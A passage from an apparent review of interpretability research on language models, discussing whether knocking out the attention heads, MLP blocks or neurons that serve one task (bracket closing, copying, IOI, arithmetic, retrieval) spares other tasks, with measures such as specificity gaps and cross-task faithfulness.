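The 26-component bracket circuit in Pythia-1B is much better established than the bracket axis in the small model. To find candidate components, Ji and colleagues first zeroed each of the 144 components individually. They also started from a model with components knocked out and restored them greedily until the model recovered 80% of its normal margin between the correct closing bracket and a randomly chosen wrong one. They then assigned roles to the candidates using attention patterns, probes and further interventions.

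Greedy restoration helps account for redundancy. Knocking out all eight first-layer heads together did far more damage than the sum of their individual effects, so a profile built from single knockouts would understate their importance. But almost any task probably needs the first layer, so we learn little about brackets from finding it in the circuit.

The best evidence that the circuit does something specific to brackets comes from the directions in which its components write. Ji and colleagues identified four sets of directions:

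| Information | Number of directions |
|---|---|
| Which token has just arrived | 11 |
| Which brackets are open, and their types | 24 |
| Position in the text | 32 |
| Which closer to predict | 3 |

When they kept only these directions in the outputs of 24 components, about 76% of the margin remained on new strings. Removing the record of open brackets lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. Removing the three directions for the closer from 15 components lowered accuracy to 39.3%.

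The token and position directions could easily be useful for copying and word completion too, but the record of open brackets seems much more specialized. Ji and colleagues didn't test whether removing that record also damages another task. If removing it left copying intact, that would be good evidence that the two tasks are separate in the model even where they share components.

Many of the prompts could be solved without a full record of open brackets. In their main set of strings, Ji and colleagues opened a new bracket 45% of the time when opening and closing were both legal, so about 55% of closers come directly after their opener, as in `[ ]`. The model could get these right by pairing the last token with its partner or by copying an earlier `[ ]`. If it used a separate mechanism for them, accuracy should probably have stayed well above 14.8% when the record was removed. But the record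 includes the type of the most recent open bracket, which a shortcut for adjacent pairs might also need. Testing adjacent and distant pairs separately would help show whether removing the record breaks one mechanism or two.

Ji and colleagues also found an example of why probes can't identify a circuit on their own. A probe could read the number of open brackets from the model before any training, with an $R^2$ of 0.864. The probe's $R^2$ for the distance to the most recent open bracket rose from 0.034 to 0.684 during training, so that distance is easier to tie to learning.

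It's uncertain how far the circuit applies outside artificial strings of brackets. Ji and colleagues compared the effect of knocking out each component with a measure of how tightly the loss constrains its weights. The rank correlation was 0.64 on the artificial strings but 0.16 for brackets in natural text. This could mean that different components matter in natural text, or just that the measure works less well there.

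### Two ways to copy

Larger models copy text in more than one way. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models use ordinary induction heads to copy text token by token, and other heads, which the paper calls concept induction heads, to copy whole words. They studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia-6.9B.

They gave each model a prompt with a repeated sequence, then a corrupted prompt in which the first copy of the sequence contained different tokens. Next they took one head's output from the original prompt and inserted it into the corrupted one. The head's score is the average rise in the probability of the right continuation:

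$$\text{score}(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{target} \mid \text{corrupted, with } h \text{ restored}) - P(\text{target} \mid \text{corrupted})\big]$$

For token copying, the target was the next token in a random sequence. For concept copying, it was the second piece of a word or name, such as "ax" in "waxwing", which one tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The researchers restored the head's output one position before the word began, so a high score suggests that the head had already retrieved more than the first piece.

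Restoring a head in a corrupted prompt is the reverse of knocking it out, and the two methods can identify different heads. If two heads are redundant, restoring one brings the answer back, even though knocking out one has no effect. If the answer needs both heads, restoring only one may have no effect.

The token and concept scores weren't correlated across heads, and the two sets of top-scoring heads had little overlap. Concept heads were mostly in the early-to-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more common in late layers. The two kinds of head also attended to different parts of a word. When the model was about to copy "windowpane", token heads attended to its first piece and concept heads to its last. A few heads did some of both kinds of copying.

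Feucht and colleagues also checked whether concept heads copy any several tokens at once. They measured how much each head raised the probability of the second token in a random sequence. The largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real words and names. The concept heads therefore seem to copy meaningful units rather than arbitrary runs of tokens.

#### What knockouts of the two routes damaged

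Feucht and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the top-scoring heads of each kind with averages over 1,024 random documents. The models had to read a list of ten words and continue a second list with the same words, their translations, or another related form. In Llama 2 7B, the loss in performance depended on the task.

| Task | Token heads knocked out | Concept heads knocked out |
|---|---|---|
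| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little effect |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Little effect | Accuracy drops |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Changing words to capitals | Little effect | Little effect |

This is strong evidence that the two tasks rely on at least partly separate components. The two knockouts affect copying random tokens and translating in opposite ways, so the results can't be explained just by one task being more fragile. Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B gave similar results. In Pythia-6.9B, knocking out concept heads again did the most damage to tasks that depend on meaning, but the effects of knocking out token heads were less clear.

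Word length could have skewed the comparison, because Feucht and colleagues had used multi-token words to identify the concept heads. When they limited the lists to single-token words, the same pattern appeared, but the two routes were less distinct. They suggest that token heads can help with tasks that depend on meaning when each word is a single token.

When Feucht and colleagues knocked out 32 token heads in Llama 2 7B, the model paraphrased a sentence it had been asked to copy, keeping most of the meaning but dropping a phrase and changing the word order. With the same number knocked out, Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as a one-line list expression. They chose 32 heads, about 3% of the total in either model, because this produced paraphrasing without stopping copying altogether.

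Either route can copy an English word, so knocking out just one does little damage, and both get low importance scores. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that neither group of heads is involved in copying. Random tokens avoid this problem because only the token route can copy them, but a profile based on random tokens will miss the other route.

Even the token route can contain specialized heads. In the small model, induction head 1:7 formed several thousand training steps before head 1:6. Wang and colleagues measured how much information each head's weights held about ordinary text and about code at the end of training. The two heads scored nearly the same on ordinary text, but head 1:6 scored clearly higher on code. Two copying datasets could therefore give noticeably different profiles.

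### Completing a word

A model can complete a word by copying if the word is already in the text, as in the "sapiens" example. Feucht and colleagues' concept score measures almost exactly this kind of copying, and the heads that score highest on it are mostly different from the heads that copy random tokens.

This makes contamination harder to detect. If many completion prompts repeat an earlier word, the completion profile will partly measure copying by concept heads, while a copying profile based on random tokens mostly measures token heads. The two profiles could therefore correlate weakly even though the completion data involve a lot of copying.

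If the word hasn't appeared before, the model must rely on what it learned in training to complete it. In the small model, the multigram heads most likely do this, because the pieces of a familiar word are a common sequence of tokens. Several of these heads specialize in sequences that include split words or names. For example, head 1:1 is especially involved in proper nouns and in completing "th" to "than" after "more". It is also one of the heads on the opposite side of the copying axis from the copying circuit.

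That is consistent with copying and word completion using different heads, but Wang and colleagues didn't separate the pieces of a word from other common sequences. A head that predicts "ength" after "wa" and "vel" may predict the next word of a stock phrase in the same way. The small model also has no MLP blocks, so results from it don't show how larger models complete unfamiliar words. In a model with MLP blocks, those blocks may hold some of the knowledge of which pieces belong together, and comparing only attention heads would miss it.

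## Does knocking out one task's circuit spare the other task?

Knocking out one task's circuit usually harms the other task too, if the circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Removing a few well-chosen heads can badly damage one ability and barely affect others, but those heads are a small part of the components the model needs for that ability.

In a full set of cross-task knockouts, a researcher removes each task's circuit in turn and measures how much accuracy every task loses. The results fill a table with one row per circuit and one column per task.

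### Double dissociation

The method comes from neuropsychology. Brain damage might leave one patient unable to form lasting memories but still able to repeat a string of digits, while another patient can form lasting memories but can't repeat the digits. Neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation, and they have often taken it as evidence that two abilities depend on separate parts of the brain. The first patient alone would be much weaker evidence, because forming lasting memories might just be harder and so be affected first by any damage, but the second patient rules out that explanation.

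Feucht and colleagues found a double dissociation of this kind. Removing token heads stopped the copying of random tokens but barely affected translation, and removing concept heads had roughly the opposite effect.

Plaut (1995) showed in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* that two tasks don't necessarily use separate parts of a network just because each can be damaged more than the other. He damaged an artificial neural network that pronounced words by way of their meanings. Some damage hurt concrete words more than abstract ones and other damage did the opposite, although the network had no separate component for either kind of word. Both kinds used the whole network but relied on its connections to different degrees.

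Accuracy can show a complete double dissociation between two tasks even when both use the same two groups of heads. Suppose punctuation and copying each need at least 5 units of evidence for the right answer, and the intact model supplies 10 for each. The first group supplies 7 of the units for punctuation and 3 for copying, and the second group supplies the rest. Knocking out the first group leaves punctuation with 3 units and copying with 7, so punctuation fails and copying remains perfect. Knocking out the second group has the opposite result. Measuring the logit margin would reveal the shared reliance, because either knockout lowers the margin on both tasks.

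Plaut also found that lesions of the same size could have quite different effects, depending on which connections they hit. A researcher who tries many sets of heads and reports the pair with the sharpest contrast could therefore find a dissociation partly by luck. Testing the chosen sets on new prompts helps, but it doesn't show that another set of the same size would behave the same way.

Jonas and Kording (2017) raise a different objection in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated the processor of an early games console, removed each of its 3,510 transistors individually, and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the other 385 stopped one or two.

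Knocking out some transistors stopped only Donkey Kong, but Jonas and Kording argue that calling them Donkey Kong transistors would be badly misleading. Transistors implement simple functions, such as adding numbers, and a game that fails without one needs a function that other games might need too. Similarly, a head that matters to punctuation but not to copying or word completion may matter to another task that nobody has tested.

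Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had run a single operation over and over. This is a good reason to prefer narrow tasks such as bracket closing to broad ones such as writing code. The objection is weaker for someone who only wants to disable one ability. A list of transistors that stop Donkey Kong is useful to them whatever the transistors do, as long as the only other games that matter are the ones tested.

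### Fragile tasks and disruptive circuits

A dissociation is rarely all or nothing, so researchers need a measure of degree. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that task $A$ loses when task $B$'s circuit is knocked out. Li and Subramani define the specificity gap of task $A$, among $n$ tasks, as

$$G_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

This is the damage to a task from losing its own circuit minus the average damage from losing other tasks' circuits. The numbers in the invented example below are percentage points of accuracy.

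| Circuit knocked out | Punctuation's loss | Copying's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 30 | 55 |
| Copying | 25 | 60 |

The average damage is 42.5 points, so both circuits clearly matter. But the specificity gap is only 5 points for each task ($30-25$ for punctuation and $60-55$ for copying). Knocking out the punctuation circuit damages copying more than punctuation (55 points versus 30), so someone who saw only that row might think the circuit was mislabeled.

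Splitting each entry into four parts makes the pattern clearer:

$$\Delta_A^B = \mu + f_A + d_B + s_{AB}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average damage, $f_A$ is how fragile task $A$ is, $d_B$ is how disruptive circuit $B$ is, and $s_{AB}$ is what remains for that pair. Punctuation loses 27.5 points on average and copying loses 57.5, so their fragilities are −15 and +15. Both circuits do 42.5 points of damage on average, so neither is more disruptive. The remainder is +2.5 when the task's own circuit is knocked out and −2.5 when the other task's circuit is. General damage and the greater fragility of copying therefore account for almost all the damage in the table.

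The specificity gap cancels out a task's fragility, which is in both terms, but not differences in how disruptive the circuits are. Suppose the copying circuit were larger, and knocking it out did 20 more points of damage to both tasks. Punctuation would still lose 30 points when its own circuit was knocked out, but it would lose 45 when copying's was, for a gap of −15. Copying's gap would rise to 25, and the average of the two gaps would still be 5. Averaging the gaps over all the tasks cancels out differences in disruptiveness, as long as every circuit is tested on every task, but a single task's gap can be misleading.

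The gap also shrinks when a knockout does too much damage. If the model got only 25% of the punctuation prompts right before any knockout, knocking out either circuit could reduce its accuracy to zero. The gap would then be zero even if the circuits were very different. Using smaller knockouts or measuring the logit margin would help show whether the circuits differ.

Removing any large set of components will do some harm, so the researcher also runs a matched control, knocking out the same number of heads and MLP blocks chosen at random from outside the circuit. If the control also lowers punctuation accuracy by 25 points, then knocking out the copying circuit in the example did no more harm to punctuation than the circuit's size would predict. Li and Subramani call the excess damage "necessity", which is accuracy after the control knockout minus accuracy after the circuit knockout, divided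 by the intact model's accuracy.

### Whole circuits and single neurons

Li and Subramani measured both quantities in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: two versions of Gemma 2, two of Llama 3.2, and Qwen3 4B. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions, indirect object identification (IOI), questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and hard sections of ARC, a set of school science questions.

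For each of 1,000 prompts, they took the 10% of components with the highest gradient scores. A task's circuit contained every component that was in that top 10% for at least half of the prompts. They then zeroed each circuit and tested the model on 200 new prompts per task. They did the same for circuits made of individual MLP neurons.

| Unit | Scoring method | Share of a prompt's own circuit covered by the task circuit (median) | Specificity gap, zero knockout | Specificity gap, mean knockout |
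|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, knocking out another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as knocking out its own. Most of the same components recurred from prompt to prompt, so these circuits were consistent, but they were not specific to their tasks. Neuron circuits were much more specific but less consistent, since the recurring neurons made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical prompt.

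#### How much of this comes from the MLP blocks?

Depending on the model and task, the EAP-IG circuit for a single prompt contained on average between 61% and 100% of the model's MLP blocks. Few abilities are likely to survive the loss of most of a model's MLP blocks, so a gap of 0.7 points may reflect the size and makeup of the circuits more than how the tasks are organized.

The matched control is also weaker in Gemma 2 2B because the addition circuit contains nearly all of the 26 MLP blocks. Only two or three are left for building a control with the same composition.

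The RelP results fit this explanation fairly well. The average gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where the gaps are 13.1 and 13.7. In the Llama and Qwen models, the gaps are between −1.0 and 1.1. RelP seems to select at most about half of the MLP blocks in the Gemma models and usually more than half in the others, judging from the sizes and composition of the circuits. The circuits with fewer MLP blocks are more specific, though the models also differ in other ways.

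Knocking out RelP circuits also did barely more damage than the controls did, with an average necessity of 0.11, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG. A circuit can score low even if knocking it out does damage, because the control removes just as many MLP blocks and may therefore do nearly as much.

#### Removing only what two circuits don't share

Li and Subramani then divided each pair of circuits into a shared core and the components found in only one of the two. They used a stricter definition for this test, keeping only components that appeared in the circuit for every prompt. Knocking out the shared core caused the largest drop on every task except addition.

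In most cases, removing the components found in only one task's circuit hurt the other tasks about as much as that task, or more. For logical expressions, IOI and the colour questions, removing them did little more damage than random controls. Li and Subramani suggest that these components are noise from the scoring method, or that they help with the task but can't support it alone.

Addition was the exception. Knocking out the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. Addition's circuits had the most MLP blocks in every model, so these components may include blocks that the other circuits leave out. Still, a difference that large is good evidence that some components in these models matter especially for arithmetic.

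#### The components that all six tasks share

In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads) belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits. Some overlap is inevitable because most circuits contain most of the MLP blocks. But if each circuit's MLP blocks were chosen at random, only about three of the model's 28 would be in all six. The actual 14 is far more, so the models do seem to have a core shared across circuits.

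Li and Subramani looked at where the three heads attend, using 16 prompts per task. One head in layer 4 sends 76% of its attention to the beginning-of-text token and only 10% to the body of the prompt. Researchers call such a head an attention sink, and it probably moves little information about the task. A head in layer 15 sends 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, especially to the digits in addition, the truth values in logical expressions and the names in IOI. The third head, in layer 9, divides its attention between the beginning of the text and the body, and attends strongly to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

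These look like general-purpose heads, but attention patterns show only where the heads get their information. The 14 MLP blocks make up most of the core, and Li and Subramani leave studying them to future work.

#### Are neurons more specific, or just fewer?

Knocking out a neuron circuit removes much less of the model. In Gemma 2 2B, these circuits contain 2,242 neurons on average, under 1% of the total. Their specificity may therefore come partly from removing less of the model rather than from using neurons as the unit. The neuron gaps did shrink with larger circuits, falling to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and 14.8 with RelP when the circuits were built from the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%. When Li and Subramani built circuits from only the top 1% of heads and MLP blocks, the addition circuit was specific in most models.

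Size is probably not the whole explanation, because neuron circuits for different tasks also share almost no neurons. The two ARC tasks are the only clear exception, with overlaps between 0.35 and 0.56. This lowers their specificity gaps, because the average drop from knocking out other tasks' circuits includes the drop from the other ARC task's circuit. If a task lost 60 points when its own circuit was knocked out, 60 when a close relative's was, and 20 for each of four unrelated circuits, its gap would be 32 points, but 40 without the relative.

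Even knocking out a neuron circuit harms other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, knocking out a task's own neuron circuit removed 55% to 100% of its accuracy across addition, the colour questions and the two ARC tasks. Knocking out another task's circuit removed 26% to 31%. Deleting one of these abilities by removing its neurons would therefore seriously damage the others.

Knocking out the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy on the task unchanged. Li and Subramani investigated this using sparse autoencoder features. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts had no effect on accuracy, but removing the top 10% of features for each prompt lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary by prompt. When consistency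 is low, as it is for neuron circuits, a task circuit built from what most prompts have in common can therefore leave out the part that does the task.

Apart from this, the feature circuits behaved much like the neuron circuits. Their average specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and MLP blocks. Feature circuits needed about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits and were slightly more consistent, though most of that improvement came from addition. The result is preliminary because Li and Subramani had suitable autoencoders for only this model.

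### Five heads that matter to one ability

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach a much more optimistic conclusion in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. In six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, they looked for five attention heads whose removal would make the model worse at mathematics, code generation, swearing or rhyming.

Testing every head individually would take over 1,000 evaluations in Llama 3.1 8B. They instead zeroed random groups of heads, measured accuracy each time, and fitted the model

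$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \varepsilon$$

Each entry of $y$ is the accuracy in one run. The matching row of $\Phi$ has a 1 for every head removed in that run and a 0 for every other head, and $x$ contains the estimated effect of removing each head. The fit penalizes the absolute size of the effects, which pushes most of them to zero. This works if few heads matter and their effects roughly add up. For mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, 100 runs were enough, each with about 20 heads removed.

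The method will mostly miss redundant heads, because each run removes only 2% of the heads and so removes any two particular heads together only about once in 2,500 runs. The heads it finds are therefore likely to be those without a good backup.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the six models lost after removing the top five heads, as a range. For swearing, it shows the percentage drop in the number of swear words. The last column is an average over four general benchmarks of reading, common sense and knowledge.

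| Ability | Loss on that ability | Loss on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | 22.8 to 60.5 | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| Code generation | 6.9 to 49.0 | 0.7 to 3.7 |
| Swearing | 21.8 to 80.0 | 0.1 to 1.5 |
| Rhyming | 17.4 to 32.7 | 0.5 to 3.6 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the chosen heads lowered accuracy on the word problems by 40.6 points, while removing five random heads lowered it by about 6. Removing the chosen heads also lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points. Two of them accounted for most of the loss, and earlier research had found that these two attend to the first and second number in a sum. The evidence for swearing is much weaker because it comes from only 12 prompts.

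These results are mostly single dissociations. Bair and colleagues compare each ability with the general benchmarks, but their detailed results don't include how knocking out the maths heads affects code, or how knocking out the code heads affects maths, so we can't calculate a specificity gap between the two.

The abilities may also be easier to disrupt than performance on the benchmarks. Suppose a word problem takes ten steps and a knockout lowers the model's success rate on each step from 98% to 90%. The model would then solve 35% of the problems instead of 82%, while its accuracy on one-step questions would fall by only 8 points. This compounding can't explain the 60.2-point loss on the arithmetic test, where the model only has to choose between given answers. But in Llama 3.2 1B, knocking out the heads found on word problems lowered accuracy by 22.8 points on those problems and by only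 2 on arithmetic, so these heads may not be general maths heads.

Averaging four benchmarks also hides some of the side effects. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing the code heads lowered the average by 3.7 points, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell from 80.4% to 71.3%.

### Why the two results differ

Both studies tested the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B, so differences between models can't fully explain their different results. In that model, Bair and colleagues lowered accuracy on word problems by 40.8 points and the general average by 1.3. Li and Subramani found an average specificity gap of only 0.2 points with EAP-IG.

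The way Bair and colleagues selected heads might explain the difference. Their regression uses only accuracy on the target task, so it doesn't look for heads that harm that task more than others. But they also filtered out what they call universal heads, which affect many tasks at once. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing one universal head in the second layer lowered the average of the two maths tests by 81.3 points, code by 63.4 and the general benchmarks by 37.9. That head did more damage to maths than the five maths heads together. If they had kept it, the maths set would have looked no more specific than Li and Subramani's circuits.

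Filtering can't explain every result, however. They reported no universal heads in Qwen 2.5 3B, yet removing five heads from that model lowered accuracy on word problems by 31.7 points and the general average by only 0.7 points.

Excluding MLP blocks probably matters more. Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct have about 60 components each, including 17 to 28 of the model's 28 MLP blocks. Bair and colleagues removed five of the model's 672 attention heads and left every MLP block in place. But the two interventions also differ greatly in size, and the published results don't show which difference matters more. A simple test would be to knock out only the attention heads in Li and Subramani's circuits, first all of them and then the top five.

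Leaving the MLP blocks out of a knockout doesn't guarantee that the damage is specific to one task, because the universal heads are attention heads. In Li and Subramani's task pairs, many of the components that belonged to just one task's circuit were also attention heads, and removing each set of these single-task components mostly didn't have a specific effect either.

The two studies also had different aims. Li and Subramani removed most of the components a task regularly uses and found that other tasks use them too. Bair and colleagues looked for a small set of heads that one ability can't do without. They acknowledge that these heads don't form a complete circuit, because the models performed poorly when most of the other heads were removed. Both results would hold if an ability depended on many shared components plus a few heads of its own. The two studies largely agree on arithmetic,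 since addition was also the one task for which Li and Subramani found clearly specific components.

### Retrieval heads and related tasks

Knocking out the attention heads that one task uses to retrieve facts from a long text can also damage similar tasks. Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues tested this in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, using eight tasks that involve extracting facts from American companies' annual reports. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they ranked the retrieval heads for each task, knocked out the top heads for one task and measured accuracy on all eight. The damage spread broadly across tasks within each model. They didn't knock out any MLP blocks, so this is further evidence that restricting a knockout to heads doesn't make it specific to one task.

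They also compared models to separate how easily each task breaks from how disruptive it is to remove each task's head group. How disruptive a group was in one model hardly predicted how disruptive the same task's group was in another ($R^2$ of 0.02 to 0.15, after allowing for the number of heads removed). The tasks that collapsed were more similar across models ($R^2$ of 0.18 to 0.59). A large drop on a task may therefore reflect how easily that task breaks rather than how closely the missing heads were tied to it. These estimates are rough because they come from only eight tasks and three models.

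The heads carried information about the answers. Restoring their normal outputs recovered much of the lost log-probability, and sometimes nearly all of it, while restoring random heads or other heads from the same layers didn't.

Yang and colleagues found a similarly uneven pattern in tasks that a model learns from examples in the prompt. They took the heads that identify the possible labels in one dataset of film reviews and knocked them out on six other datasets. In three Llama models, accuracy fell almost to zero on three of the six but fell less on two others. Two of the three worst-affected datasets involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, as does one of the two less affected ones, so the similarity of the tasks doesn't fully predict the damage.

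Some retrieval heads seem to specialize in certain tasks. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) compared how strongly each head retrieves information on different tasks. The scores were much less similar between answering questions and citing the right document for a summary than between most real tasks and their artificial versions. Such specialization would be compatible with Anand and colleagues' result, since all eight of their tasks involve finding facts in the same kind of document.

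*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) compares more distant tasks, using heads found for different relations between words, such as part and whole. In a small test with eight types of relation, the effect of an intervention carried over best to the same type and less well to related types. On unrelated types, the effect was slightly in the wrong direction. When the researchers separated the general and specific effects in a Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen model, they found that each model had a core common to the relation types and a comparatively weak part specific to each type.

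Tasks can also share heads because they have the same format. When Bair and colleagues removed one first-layer head from Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy fell by 36.7 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by 15.1 to 41.1 points on multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Arithmetic, word problems and code were almost unaffected. A researcher who compared biology only with arithmetic would call this a biology head, even though removing it also damages chemistry.

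## If two circuits share components, do they share a mechanism?

Two circuits that share most of their components may share a mechanism, but the overlap doesn't establish that they do. Both tasks might depend on components that every task needs, or they might just produce the same kind of answer. The evidence is better if the shared components play the same roles in both tasks, or if one task's circuit can do the other task.

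### Two tasks that copy a word from the prompt

The best-known case for a shared mechanism comes from Merullo and colleagues, who compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, IOI, a prompt might mention Matthew and Robert and then end with "Robert gave a ring to", and the answer is "Matthew". In the second, Colored Objects, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The model always chose the right name on IOI. On Colored Objects it always named one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time.

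They found both circuits by path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt but lets the change reach only a chosen part of the model. They looked first for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on, working backwards through the model. The circuits contain only attention heads.

| Step | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
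| Detect a repeated word | Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the second "Robert" | Mostly the same heads detect the second "pencil" |
| Use it to guide the copying | Inhibition heads signal which name to ignore | Content gatherer heads signal which object the question is about |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads copy "Matthew" | Mostly the same heads copy "blue" |

In GPT-2 Medium, the circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) and Colored Objects share 25 attention heads. The IOI circuit also has three inhibition heads and a negative mover head, which lowers the score of the word it attends to. The Colored Objects circuit also has three content gatherer heads. The two circuits therefore share 25 of the 32 heads that appear in either one, or 78%. The model has 384 heads, so two random sets of these sizes would share about two.

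#### The repair

Four heads belong only to the IOI circuit. On Colored Objects, the inhibition heads among them attend to all three colours without favouring the wrong ones, and the negative mover head mostly attends to the first token of the prompt. Merullo and colleagues predicted that the model would do better if these heads behaved as they do in IOI. They forced all four heads to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 93.7% without any new mistakes.

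The rise in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had to know the right answer to identify the wrong colours when they changed the heads. Making the negative mover head attend to two wrong answers was bound to help, and this change alone raised accuracy to 78.1%.

The effect of the inhibition heads is more informative. Changing only those three heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit. They attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Across heads, the change in a head's contribution had a rank correlation of 0.69 with its importance before the intervention.

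This is stronger evidence than overlap because the prediction could easily have failed. If the mover heads had used a different kind of signal on Colored Objects, forcing the inhibition heads to attend to the wrong colours wouldn't have redirected the mover heads. Checking that shared heads play the same role in both tasks also rules out some coincidences that counting shared heads would miss, such as a head that detects repetition in one task and copies the answer in the other.

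But the repair shows that the model could use inhibition on Colored Objects, not that it normally does. In the unmodified model, replacing the inhibition heads' outputs slightly increased the margin for the right colour. The model detects repetition and copies the answer in the same way on both tasks, but it connects these steps with different signals.

#### Which parts do other tasks use?

Merullo and colleagues also found circuits for two less similar tasks. In Greater-Than, the model completes a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Its circuit has 18 components, of which four are also in the Colored Objects circuit and three are also in the IOI circuit. Most of these shared components are induction heads. In World Capitals, the model completes "The capital of France is". Its circuit has 16 components, of which four are also in both the IOI and Colored Objects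 circuits. All four are mover heads.

These low figures show that high overlap isn't automatic in this model, but also that other tasks reuse some of what IOI and Colored Objects share. The mover heads help produce "Paris" even though "Paris" isn't in the prompt, so sharing mover heads is weak evidence that two tasks choose their answers in the same way. IOI and Colored Objects look closely related because they share the whole sequence, from detecting a repeated word to copying an answer.

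GPT-2 Medium dates from 2019, and this result is now mainly of historical interest. It shows that two tasks can share much of a mechanism, but it doesn't show how often they do in current models. Even in GPT-2 Large, only five of the ten most important heads were the same for both tasks.

### The same head can matter more to one task

Counting shared components gives the same weight to a component that both tasks depend on heavily as to one that either task barely needs. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) compares three tasks that are much more alike than IOI and Colored Objects. GPT-2 Small had to continue a sequence of numerals, number words or months spread across short sentences on topics such as when people were born.

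They found four heads that mattered to all three tasks. The table shows how much of the model's margin for the right answer disappeared when they removed each head from a combined circuit.

| Head removed | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:1 | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| 4:4 | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7:11 | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9:1 | 35% | 28% | 43% |

Head 4:4 links neighbouring items that are in the right order. It is the most important of the four heads for months and the least important for numerals. Head 7:11, which carries information about the sequence to the last token, matters about equally to all three tasks.

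The three tasks could share a mechanism despite the difference for head 4:4. Head 1:5, which links items of the same kind whether or not they are in order, also contributes to the two number tasks, but Lan and colleagues list no such effect for months. Head 1:5 may partly make up for the loss of head 4:4 in the number tasks but not in the months task.

In Llama 2 7B, removing the heads found for any of the three sequence tasks made the model fail on at least 92% of two-digit addition and subtraction problems. Removing random heads made it fail on 20% to 33%. Lan and colleagues suggest that counting and arithmetic share circuits. That is plausible, but all the tests they describe involve numbers or ordered sequences, with no unrelated control task such as IOI.

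### Running one task's circuit on another

To measure the cross-task faithfulness of task A's circuit on task B, the researcher gives the model a prompt from B but replaces every connection outside A's circuit with its value on a corrupted prompt, which calls for a different answer. The score is

$$F_{A\to B} = \frac{m_B(C_A) - m_B(\varnothing)}{m_B(M) - m_B(\varnothing)}$$

where $m_B(C_A)$ is the performance of A's circuit on task B, $m_B(M)$ is that of the intact model, and $m_B(\varnothing)$ is that of a model in which every connection has its corrupted value. A score of 1 means that A's circuit does as well as the whole model, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than the fully corrupted one.

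Hanna and colleagues compared cross-task faithfulness with component overlap on nine tasks in GPT-2 Small, another 2019 model. For each task, they used the smallest circuit they had found that scored at least 0.85 on that task. The two measures had a correlation of 0.86, so overlap looks like a good substitute for cross-task faithfulness.

Much of that correlation probably comes from the easy cases, where the tasks are either versions of one another or unrelated. Three versions of Greater-Than had overlaps of at least 0.6 and transferred well to one another, while most pairs of unrelated tasks had low overlaps and scores near zero. The unrelated pairs still had overlaps of about 0.25 or more, so two circuits can share a fair number of components even when neither is useful for the other's task.

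Moderate overlap doesn't reliably predict whether two circuits can perform each other's tasks. In the Hypernymy task, the model completes "diamonds, and other" with "gems". In Capital-Country, it completes "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania". The two circuits have an overlap of 0.58. The Hypernymy circuit scores 0.61 on Capital-Country, but the Capital-Country circuit scores only 0.2 on Hypernymy. Two of the Greater-Than circuits have only slightly more overlap, 0.64, but transfer well in both directions.

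#### Why transfer can work in only one direction

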